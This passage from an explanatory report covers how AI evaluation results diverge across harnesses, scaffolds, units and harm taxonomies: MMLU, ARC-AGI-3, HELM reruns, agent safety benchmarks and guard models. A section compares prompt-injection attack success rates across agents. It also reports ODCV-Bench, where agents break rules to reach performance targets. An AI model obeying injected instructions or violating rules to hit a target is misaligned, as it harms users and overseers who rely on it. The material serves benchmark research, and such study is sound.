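| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

The ranking also changed. LLaMA 65B led Falcon 40B by 6.6 points on HELM but trailed it by 3.9 on EleutherAI's harness. Adding a constant to every score would not have reconciled the results, because LLaMA 65B scored 14.9 points lower on EleutherAI's harness than on HELM, while GPT-NeoX scored 7.7 points higher. GPT-NeoX scored near chance on HELM and above chance on the other harness. A weak model may assign a high probability to a plausible sentence without being able to match it to a letter, but Hugging Face did not test this explanation or separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scoring.

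Hugging Face did not declare any of the three methods correct. Comparing only the four letters gives the highest scores on average, but it helps weak models by ruling out every other reply. It also requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models don't always provide.

While Hugging Face was investigating, volunteers changed EleutherAI's harness to work like the original code and match its scores. This fixed the leaderboard, but "MMLU on lm-evaluation-harness" could now refer to either of two tests, depending on the version.

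According to *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which develops HELM, reran the whole test on the major models. It used the same five examples per subject and had each model write the answer letter itself. The center published every prompt and answer and compared the results with the developers' own figures. One family of models, Claude, still needed a different prompt.

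### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The gap can be even larger for a current model. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the organization behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so a model can solve a game and still lose points.

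ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model chooses which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, that harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation to make room for more.

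| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does. The gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. Memory mattered more than effort, since Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than on Standard with the maximum. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100.

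OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize itself ran the later tests of Astra and also found a large difference.

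Many news reports soon compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses, with Sol's from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own coverage made this mistake. It gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still an eightfold increase.

In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* wrongly compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two models ran on different harnesses and played different games. OpenAI used the public set, while ARC Prize's July 2026 report on Opus 5 gives the 30.2% for the semi-private set. On the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

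There are good reasons to keep both harnesses. ARC Prize wants to measure the model, not the skill of the engineers around it. In a test with Duke University, described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. These settings may differ between companies, as long as each company reports its settings and the cost.

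The more capable harness is usually the better choice for testing dangerous abilities. Evaluators want to know what a determined user could get the model to do, and such a user would switch on the memory features. An evaluator who had only the Standard result for Astra would have badly underestimated the model's abilities. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies.

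Published figures can change too. TNW reports that a Fortune journalist compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered results. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Sol's score on ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points. That may be true, but people who cited the page at different times on the same day could have different numbers without knowing why.

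### A common record for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common schema for evaluation results and a public database to hold them. The project collects results from harnesses, leaderboards and papers rather than running tests itself, and stores them in the same format, as Croissant does for dataset descriptions. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results.

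Each record has up to five blocks:

1. *Source.* Who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, and whether the contributor ran it or copied the result from a paper or leaderboard.
2. *Model.* The model's name and how the tester reached it, either through a company's service or on a local inference engine.
3. *Generation settings.* Temperature, the limit on answer length and similar choices.
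4. *Results.* Each score with its range, its margin of error and whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, but poor on many programming tests.
5. *Individual answers.* An optional second file with the prompt, reply and score for each question, including tool calls if the model is an agent.

The standard requires only a few fields. If a leaderboard never published its sampling temperature, that field stays empty instead of being filled with a default value. Batzner and colleagues chose this approach because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results, but it means a valid record can still lack the information needed to compare it with another.

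Contributors don't have to fill in the fields by hand, because the project has converters for HELM, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, and the UK AI Security Institute's test software, Inspect. HELM spreads a single run over at least four files, so its converter takes the settings from one and the score for each question from another. lm-evaluation-harness often stores the model's details as one long string, so its converter has to guess which part is the name.

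Like other converters, these can change results without warning. If EleutherAI's harness saved no numerical score for a question, the converter records a score of 0 and marks the answer wrong. Leaving the field empty would be better, because on a test where 1 means a harmful answer and 0 a safe one, a missing result would look like safe behavior.

A validator checks that each file has the required fields and the right types of data, and warns of likely duplicates. It can't check whether the contents are true. Nobody may edit a record after the project accepts it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays with a note pointing to its replacement. If OpenAI's launch figures had been in such a database, each version would still be on record.

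The project also keeps results that contradict each other. Both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores are valid records, and a reader can see that they came from different harnesses.

### What the collected records leave out

The database covers 22,235 model names, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. The number of distinct models is probably smaller. The list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each, and it also has an entry for humans.

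The inference platform is missing or unknown in 98% of rows. When Batzner and colleagues give each of the 31 formats equal weight, an average of 27% of rows name the platform and 23% give the temperature. These averages describe the typical format, while a share of all rows describes the typical result in the database, so the two can differ widely. For example, if one format has 9,000 rows without a temperature and another has 1,000 rows with one, 10% of all rows give the temperature, but the average for the two formats is 50%.

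The 98% figure does not just reflect how contributors collected the rows that came through alphaXiv, which make up about 71% of the database. Only about 2,400 rows in total name a platform. Even if all of them came from other sources, at least 96% of the rows from those sources would still lack a platform name (calculated from the published counts).

A more serious problem is the schema's separate field for local engines. Someone who ran a model on their own computer with vLLM should leave the platform field empty and name vLLM in the other field, so the 98% may include some properly documented results. The figure fits the reporting gaps that Pape and colleagues found when they screened 35,000 conference papers, but it is better evidence that settings are hard to find than that researchers never recorded them.

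Most of the collected results also have little to do with safety. None of the 25 most common benchmarks appears to be mainly a safety test, although two, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, include safety scores.

### Perplexity per token and per word

Two harnesses can agree completely about a model and still report different numbers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. To calculate it, a program adds up the model's loss over the text (the loss is higher the less probable the model considered the actual words), divides the total by the length of the text, and takes the exponential:

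perplexity = exp(*L* / *N*).

Here *L* is the total loss and *N* the length. One program may count the length in tokens and another in words.

Batzner and colleagues compare two programs on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A script that came with the compression method GPTQ counts tokens and gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47. EleutherAI's harness counts words and gives 8.79. The total loss is the same in both cases, so the two figures reveal the ratio of tokens to words:

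ln 8.7939 / ln 5.4687 = 2.174 / 1.699 ≈ 1.28.

Llama's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces about 1.28 tokens per word. Anyone who knows this ratio can raise 5.47 to the power of 1.28 to get the other figure, 8.79.

The ratio depends on the model, so the same conversion would not work for both. For OPT-6.7B, another language model, the per-token and per-word figures are 10.86 and 12.29, which implies about 1.05 tokens per word. Llama leads OPT-6.7B by 5.4 points when both are measured per token, but by only 3.5 when they are measured per word.

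Engineers often use perplexity to check whether compression has damaged a model. Suppose someone compresses Llama-2-7B, measures a perplexity of 8.9 with EleutherAI's harness, and compares it with a published 5.47 for the original. The compression seems to have ruined the model, but the published figure is perplexity per token, while the harness reports perplexity per word, which is 8.79 for the original. The schema helps prevent this mistake by listing "word perplexity" and "token perplexity" as separate measures.

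### Rerunning published HELM results

Saved answers allow a closer check of published results than average scores do. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each new score with the one HELM had published. They matched questions by a hash of the prompt and correct answer, rather than by question number, to make sure they were comparing the same ones. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The disagreements between the new and published results had several causes.

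The three combinations that didn't match all involved Entity-Matching, which tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same item. The original and the rerun used the same data, recipe and random seed, and both had 1,000 questions with the same numbers, but none of the questions were the same. HELM builds a table of product pairs with pandas, a library for handling data, and then picks rows at random. A newer version of pandas put the rows in a different order, so the same random choices picked different pairs. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running the recipe with both versions, each of which reproduced one of the two sets of questions. Someone who had matched the questions by number would have compared answers to 1,000 pairs of unrelated questions without noticing.

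The largest disagreement among the matched combinations was for Pythia on a reasoning test. All its published answers were empty and scored zero, while those from the rerun had text and sometimes earned points. The original run had used a hosted service, and the rerun used the Transformers library. The model had also answered in the original run, but each answer began with a line break, and the test's settings cut off everything from the first line break onward. HarmBench would have passed these empty answers.

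*Random sampling.* On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. The test uses a temperature of 1.0, so even two runs with identical software would differ. If a model has a probability *p* of getting a point on a question, two independent runs give it the same score with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

With *p* at about 4% for every question, the formula gives 92%. Two runs that almost always fail will also agree, so the agreement doesn't mean that the model reliably knows the facts. The agreement matches the formula only approximately because the published run saved one answer per question and the rerun saved five.

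Some answers, most of them from Pythia, differed even though the questions were the same and the test used no random sampling. The cause could be the model file, compression, rounding or the engine, but the saved records don't contain enough detail to tell which.

The rerun covers only three small models, all several years old, so we can't infer from it how often such problems occur in current evaluations. It is more useful as a demonstration of method. Comparing average scores would have missed the Entity-Matching problem if the two sets of questions had been equally difficult.

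Results for agents can also disagree because of the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. In the database's results for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the scaffold, just as the ranking of LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B depended on the harness.

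### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined what the papers behind well-known benchmarks disclose. They started after finding two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and having trouble deciding which to cite. The two evaluations used different scaffolds, and one scaffold had changed in the meantime.

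Despite the title, only eight of the twelve papers introduce agent benchmarks. The other four introduce older tests with fixed questions, including MMLU. One auditor read each paper and its code repository, and scored each field 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four fixed-question benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
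| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model, engine and sampling | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers met the standard for reporting the cost of running the model, and none fully identified the software environment in which the agent worked. Some named a container image, a packaged copy of that environment. But maintainers can change an image's contents without changing its name, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi require a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do.

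The last field matters most for safety. Suppose two agents each complete 10% of the harmful tasks in a test. One refuses the remaining 90%, while the second attempts them but fails because of broken tools. Their scores are identical, but the second agent could become much more dangerous once somebody repairs the tools. Of the eight agent papers, only the AgentBench paper included a full table of failures by type. It also had the highest overall score, 0.70.

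The gap between the agent average of 0.38 and the fixed-question average of 0.66 is less reliable than it looks. Leaving out the scaffold field, which applies only to agents, lowers the agent average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this field pulls the average down. The scoring of cost also seems inconsistent. The programming test MBPP got full marks for reporting the computing power and carbon emissions of training, while SWE-bench reported its training time but got zero because it had not reported the cost of running the models. If MBPP also got zero for cost, the fixed-question average would drop to 0.59.

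A second auditor might disagree about several other scores. AgentBench got full marks for its model settings without naming the engine, the random seed or the test date. The auditor scored OSWorld and MLE-bench from their abstracts and code repositories, because web versions of the papers failed to load, and may have missed details in the full text. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the work a pilot and acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

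The audit is also limited to papers that introduced benchmarks. Most of the scores that people compare come from later papers and company announcements, which might disclose more or less. The finding about software environments is the firmest because checking whether a paper gives a digest takes the least judgment.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions in the twelve papers but no false statements. They therefore recommend that harnesses record the settings automatically, and they provide additions of about 30 lines that make two agent programs do this. Their validator checks only the form of the record, so it would accept an implausible value such as a temperature of 999.

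### Differences a schema removes and differences it only reveals

A common schema can remove differences in how people record results. Once HELM's and EleutherAI's files are converted to the same layout, an analyst no longer needs separate code for each. The schema also specifies whether lower scores are better. If the record includes the number of tokens and words, the analyst can also convert between per-token and per-word perplexity.

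A shared schema can't remove differences in what the testers did. HELM's record of LLaMA 65B contains the letters the model wrote, while the record from EleutherAI's harness contains the probabilities of complete answers. Nobody can calculate one from the other, even if both are in the same file format. The schema shows that the two scores measure different things, but somebody still has to run the model again with a single method. For Entity-Matching, a hash shows that the questions changed, but only a rerun on the same questions would give comparable scores.

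Sometimes a difference between two scores should be kept because they measure different things. Astra has one ARC-AGI-3 score for the model with a minimal memory and another for the model as customers can use it. A record should label both clearly so that nobody compares one model's minimal-memory score with another model's customer-version score.

If nobody recorded a setting, the schema can only show an empty field. Suppose an old paper gives LLaMA 65B a score of 55% on MMLU without naming the harness. That could be a poor result on HELM or a good one on the early version of EleutherAI's harness. The database would accept the record with a warning, but the harness could be identified later only if the researchers still had their files.

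Rerunning every evaluation isn't realistic, and saving the settings the first time is far cheaper. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their database would cost about $220,000 with a mid-priced model, or $370,000 with an expensive one. These figures assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark, so including tests of agents and reasoning models would make them much higher.

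It is uncertain whether people will keep good records, because such records are a public good, like a shared evaluation harness. Batzner and colleagues expect some laboratories to keep leaving out details of their closed models. Their schema only partly covers multi-agent systems and comparisons by human judges. Moghadasi and Ghaderi have published another schema with many of the same fields, so people may soon need a converter between the two.

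A leaderboard could do more than a voluntary database. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that its maintainers accept a settings file with each score, check it, and show readers which fields are missing. The maintainers could also group results by benchmark version and scaffold, so that comparable scores appear together. This requires no agreement between laboratories. A leaderboard that refused incomplete entries might lose some well-known models. It could start by ranking only results that include the harness name, harness version and sampling settings, and listing the rest separately.

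## Comparisons of safety benchmarks and harm categories

Two teams can test the same model with the same engine and harness and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they define harm or success differently.

Even within one benchmark, a change in what the attacker is trying to achieve can reorder the models. AgentDojo tests agents for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares AgentDojo's fixed attack goals with goals closer to the user's own task. Some of the closer goals only make the result incorrect, while others are harmful. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded on the first attempt:

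| Attack goal | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Close to the task, incorrect result | 3.4% | 5.4% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Close to the task, harmful result | 1.4% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.1% |

Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 look equally safe with the fixed goals, but GLM-5.3 is almost four times as vulnerable to attacks that aim for an incorrect result. The number of attempts also matters, as GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rises from 13.7% with one attempt to 32.4% with three.

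### Forty safety benchmarks for agents

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Miles Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They searched four academic databases, followed citations and checked conference proceedings. A benchmark qualified if it tested language-model agents that can act, measured safety explicitly, and came with enough data, code or detail for others to repeat it.

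The first author read each paper and marked which of ten risks the benchmark mainly tests. Nine benchmarks cover dangers that arise between agents, seven cover tampering with an agent's memory, and six each cover privacy and loss of human control. Five each cover prompt injection and mistakes with tools, and four each cover deliberate misuse and misaligned goals. Three cover harm to the agent's surroundings, nearly all of it in simulated households. None mainly tests robustness, such as whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone rewords a request. None tests whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when it condenses a long conversation, although every agent with limited memory must eventually do some form of condensing.

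Three language models then checked the marks and left 99.1% of them unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this check is weaker than having a second person code the papers independently, because the models could see the existing marks.

They also coded how each of the 40 benchmarks works. Thirty-four run agents in a sandbox with imitation or isolated tools, and 24 measure only unsafe behavior, so an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score. Twelve report the share of attacks that succeed, but just two give more weight to serious harm. In the others, an agent that sends an unnecessary notification can lose as many points as one that transfers $10,000 to the wrong account.

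Li and colleagues argue that realistic environments reveal more unsafe behavior, but the two benchmarks they compare differ in more than realism. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of vulnerable tasks. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the failure rate was 23.9% for the safest agent in the original study. The benchmarks also used different tasks and models from different years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

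### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues collected scores for twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the choice of benchmark changes which models look safe. In AgentHarm, the user asks the agent to do something harmful. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that it can reach by breaking a rule, and a panel of AI judges scores how serious any violation is. A score of 3 or more counts as misaligned behavior.

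These are the unsafe rates for six of the models:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*. To calculate it, they ranked the models on each benchmark and added up each model's ranks. If *m* benchmarks rank *n* models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean, then without ties

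*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)].

*W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same rank total. For *m* unrelated rankings, it averages 1/*m*, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues report 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results and conclude that the benchmarks don't agree. Their published scores give about 0.2 if tied models share a rank, which is still no better than chance.

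Most of this disagreement need not be a contradiction, because the benchmarks mostly test different risks. A model can refuse harmful requests from users and still obey instructions hidden in an email, so anyone who wants one overall safety score must decide which failure is worse. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, and InjecAgent can hardly rank the models, since ten of the twelve scored zero.

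AgentDojo and InjecAgent also make it hard to believe Li and colleagues' explanation that benchmarks disagree because of their design. Li and colleagues describe each design along six dimensions: where the pressure to misbehave comes from, how realistic the environment is, what the agent can do, who or what scores it, whether the score concerns single actions or wider patterns, and whether the test also measures usefulness. The two benchmarks match on four of the six, more than any other pair, yet for three leading models one gives 100% and the other 0%.

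### A possible error in the AgentDojo scores

The three scores of 100% are suspicious. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), another test of prompt injection, finds that attacks succeed 58–59% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5–12.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. In *On Task, Off Track*, fewer than 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against newer models from the same companies. The first result comes from a different test and the second from different models, so they don't disprove the 100% scores, but together they make those scores unlikely.

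One possible explanation is that the column is inverted. Li and colleagues calculated the attack rate as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the three models listed at 100% actually had attack rates of 0%, and Grok's was 60%. This would reverse the main conclusion of the comparison, because *W* would then be about 0.56, a level of agreement that unrelated rankings would reach only about 1% of the time.

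Li and colleagues defend the figures by arguing that very capable agents follow every instruction, including an attacker's. They also point out that the ranking is nearly the same in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces. But an inverted score would be just as consistent across workplaces. Rerunning a few cases and reading what the agents did would be the quickest way to settle the question.

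Some disagreements between benchmarks don't depend on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same score on AgentHarm, but Gemini's rate on ODCV-Bench is almost four times Claude's, and the margins of error don't overlap. Llama 4 Maverick has the worst result on InjecAgent and the second best on ODCV-Bench. Judging a model by one benchmark is therefore still unsafe, but there is only weak evidence that benchmarks in general rank models at random.

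Li and colleagues want the field to settle on eight to ten benchmarks that together cover every risk. This would make results easier to compare, but any errors in those benchmarks could affect everyone who uses them.

### How guard models divide up harm

Guard models need a harm taxonomy, a list of defined categories that specifies what to flag. Each developer can write its own, so anyone comparing guard models has to translate between the lists.

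*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) maps the categories of 13 guard systems onto the six used in RabakBench, a safety benchmark for Singapore (the caption of the mapping table still gives the number of systems as 11). The six categories are hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct, and four of them have two levels of severity. The benchmark contains 1,341 texts in Singlish, the local English-based creole, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

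Lists of harm categories differ in whether they include self-harm and how they divide it. RabakBench puts suicidal thoughts in level 1 and self-harm that is happening or about to happen in level 2. OpenAI's moderation service has three self-harm categories. Chua and colleagues map the general one to both levels, "intent" to level 1 and "instructions" to level 2. Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard each have one self-harm category, which maps to both levels. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Google's Model Armor and ShieldGemma, and the Perspective API have no self-harm category.

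RabakBench gives "I've taken a bunch of pills" as an example of level 2. Suppose four systems respond to it as follows. Whether they have missed the harm depends on the scoring rule:

| Hypothetical result | Any harm category counts | Self-harm at either level | Self-harm at the right level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flags "self-harm/intent" only | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Azure flags "self-harm" | Caught | Caught | Caught |
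| Model Armor flags "dangerous content" | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Bedrock flags nothing | Missed | Missed | Missed |

OpenAI's result is arguably the most informative of the four, but it fails the strictest rule because the mapping reserves "intent" for level 1. Azure passes because its category is too broad to specify a level. Bedrock misses self-harm because its list doesn't include it. If Bedrock caught 720 of 900 other harmful texts and none of 100 about self-harm, its detection rate would be 72% with the self-harm texts and 80% without them. Which figure is fairer depends on whether the buyer needs protection against self-harm.

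Chua and colleagues used the first rule for their main results because many systems don't report categories in detail. They acknowledge that the mapping is imprecise and correctly regard this rule as less sensitive to mapping errors. However, the rule gives full credit to a system that flags a suicidal message as an insult.

The rule also can't remove the effect of missing categories. Perspective has the second-lowest average F1 score, 28.4 out of 100, partly because its developers did not include a category for misconduct, the most common harm in RabakBench. Comparisons of one system across languages are more reliable, because its categories stay the same. WildGuard's score falls from 78.9 in Singlish to 2.3 in Tamil, which is clear evidence of a language problem.

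The scores need a baseline too. Since 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of

2 × 0.766 / (1 + 0.766) = 0.867, or 86.7.

Qwen3Guard has the best average in the study, at 82.3. A high F1 score on this benchmark does not by itself show that a guard model can tell safe texts from unsafe ones, so buyers also need to know its false-alarm rate.

### Definitions about answers and definitions about people

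Llama Guard's self-harm category covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse acts of intentional self-harm". A person who writes that they have taken pills is doing none of these. If Llama Guard doesn't flag the message, that is consistent with its definition, but the mapping counts this as a miss.

In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and policies. Thirty were defined too vaguely to code. Of the other 144, they coded 104 as describing the model's output, 25 as describing the user's intent and 15 as describing the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None describes a user who reports that somebody else is hurting them. Child abuse appears in several lists, but only as something a model must not encourage or a user must not request.

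They also wrote five conversations in which a child hints at abuse or distress, and tested them on six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 responses contained the open, non-leading question that specialists recommend. Five conversations are too few to measure how often chatbots fail, but they show why the missing category matters. Translating between existing lists cannot supply a category for such messages if none of the lists has one.

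The figure of 104 probably overstates how many systems assess only the model's answers. Egal and Taskin coded the wording of each definition, not how people use the system. They put all of Perspective's categories under model output, although Perspective rates comments that people write. Llama Guard checks both users' prompts and models' answers. Their finding that no category covers abuse by another person doesn't depend on this coding choice.

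### Reasons for writing another taxonomy

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) wrote a new taxonomy of harms for *BELLS-O*, their comparison of 33 guard systems from 17 developers. They found some existing taxonomies too detailed, with more than 50 categories, and others incomplete. Some had several categories for cyberattacks but a single category for assault, drug offenses and harassment. Most were also better suited to training a model than to testing it.

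The complaint about uneven categories has a mathematical basis. Suppose a guard model catches 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks and 60% of requests for help with assault. A taxonomy with one category for each gives an average of 77.5%. One that divides cyberattacks into three categories gives

(3 × 95 + 60) / 4 = 86.25%.

The guard model hasn't changed, but it looks almost nine points better.

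Waibl and colleagues chose eleven categories and collected 100 harmful requests for each. Three categories come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offenses; and harmful manipulation. Including them helps a company show a European regulator that it has tested for those risks. Because the categories are equal in size, missing a request about nuclear weapons lowers a guard model's average score no more than missing one in the category "Integrity & Quality", so a company worried mainly about weapons would need to weight the average differently.

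These are sensible reasons, and each new project can find equally sensible ones. The result is one more list to translate.

### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has made the main attempt at a common vocabulary. Its taxonomy, which its safety benchmark AILuminate also uses, has twelve hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, defamation and sexual content.

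*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the taxonomy for a benchmark of Arabic models, reports that adoption is partial. Meta's Llama Guard and the research model PolyGuard follow the taxonomy, and another research model, DuoGuard, has nearly the same categories. The OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google moderation services included in RabakBench use their own lists, as do Qwen3Guard, BELLS-O and RabakBench itself.

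Benchmarks and models that adopt the twelve MLCommons hazards don't always define them the same way. In SalamahBench, "specialized advice" means harmful or unqualified advice without a proper disclaimer. The Llama Guard definition that Egal and Taskin quote covers responses that contain specialized financial, medical or legal advice. A correct answer about a medicine, with a disclaimer, would pass under the first definition and could fail under the second. Llama Guard also adds two hazards, election misinformation and the abuse of programs that run code. Two systems that claim to follow MLCommons may therefore still need a mapping between their categories.

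### The case for local categories

Harm categories based on laws will differ where the laws do. RabakBench counts an attack as hate only if it concerns one of eight traits that Singapore's constitution or employment guidelines protect. Sexuality isn't one of them, so the labeling instructions classify slurs about it as insults. Suppose OpenAI's service flags such a slur only as hate. If RabakBench scored each category separately, this would count as two errors, a false alarm for hate and a miss for insults, even though the service detected the slur. The same flag from Azure would not be an error, because Azure's hate category maps to either hate or insults.

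A single worldwide definition would remove this inconsistency, but someone would have to decide whether it includes sexuality. If it did, it would no longer match the Singaporean rules that a local company may need to apply. If sexuality were left out, researchers measuring hostility toward gay people would have to search for it among ordinary insults, as they do with RabakBench today.

Guard systems can also misclassify local language even when their harm categories are adequate. Singlish speakers, for example, say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) to express frustration, but most guard systems flag the phrase as serious self-harm. The remedy is local examples and training data rather than a new category.

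Abdelnasser and colleagues show that a common taxonomy can make such local failures easier to find among the harms it lists. They wrote 8,270 harmful prompts in the twelve MLCommons categories and expressed each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, for a total of 49,620. Because the categories and intended meanings stayed the same, they could measure how a change of dialect affected each kind of harm. Models ranked in roughly the same order in every variety, but a model's overall score sometimes stayed stable while one category became less safe. The taxonomy can't help with locally important harms outside the twelve categories.

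### Whether published mappings are good enough

A good mapping should let people compare systems without losing distinctions that matter locally. RabakBench's mapping partly does this by allowing one category to correspond to several and leaving a blank where nothing corresponds. Because the mapping is public, others who disagree with a particular choice can recalculate the results if they have each system's original labels.

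Some of its mappings are hard to defend, though. It maps Llama Guard's defamation category to insults. Defamation requires a false statement that could damage someone's reputation, and "You're so dumb" is an insult but hardly a factual claim. Llama Guard can therefore apply its own rules correctly and still miss most insults. Two people mapping the categories independently would probably notice such cases, and readers could use their agreement rate to judge how far to trust the other mappings.

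Waibl and colleagues assigned each prompt they borrowed from other datasets to one of their own categories, then checked by hand that it fit. This is more careful than matching category names because it doesn't assume that everything in one category belongs in another, but it takes much longer. It also doesn't solve the problem of a guard model that uses different categories from the test.

Published mappings between lists of harm categories are adequate for testing whether a system detects a kind of harm that its developer says it covers. They are poor evidence for ranking systems by category, especially when one list splits a harm that another merges with others or leaves out. A developer could support both uses by reporting results for the MLCommons hazards alongside local categories and publishing the original label for every text.

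Some newer guard models may not need a mapping. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy supplied by the user, so Chua and colleagues gave it RabakBench's own taxonomy. Its average F1 score of 81.7 was the second highest, but unlike the other systems, it had the advantage of being given the test's definitions. A company could run such a model once with the common categories, to compare results with other companies, and again with the rules of the country where the company operates.

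## Case history of interpretability tools across model architectures

Safety benchmarks and guard models are used to assess a model by its input and output text. Interpretability researchers study the calculations in between, for example to learn whether a model that gives a false answer has the correct one stored internally. Their tools depend on how the model's code is organized, so a tool written for one architecture may crash on another, or keep running and give wrong results.

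### Hooks and the names of layers

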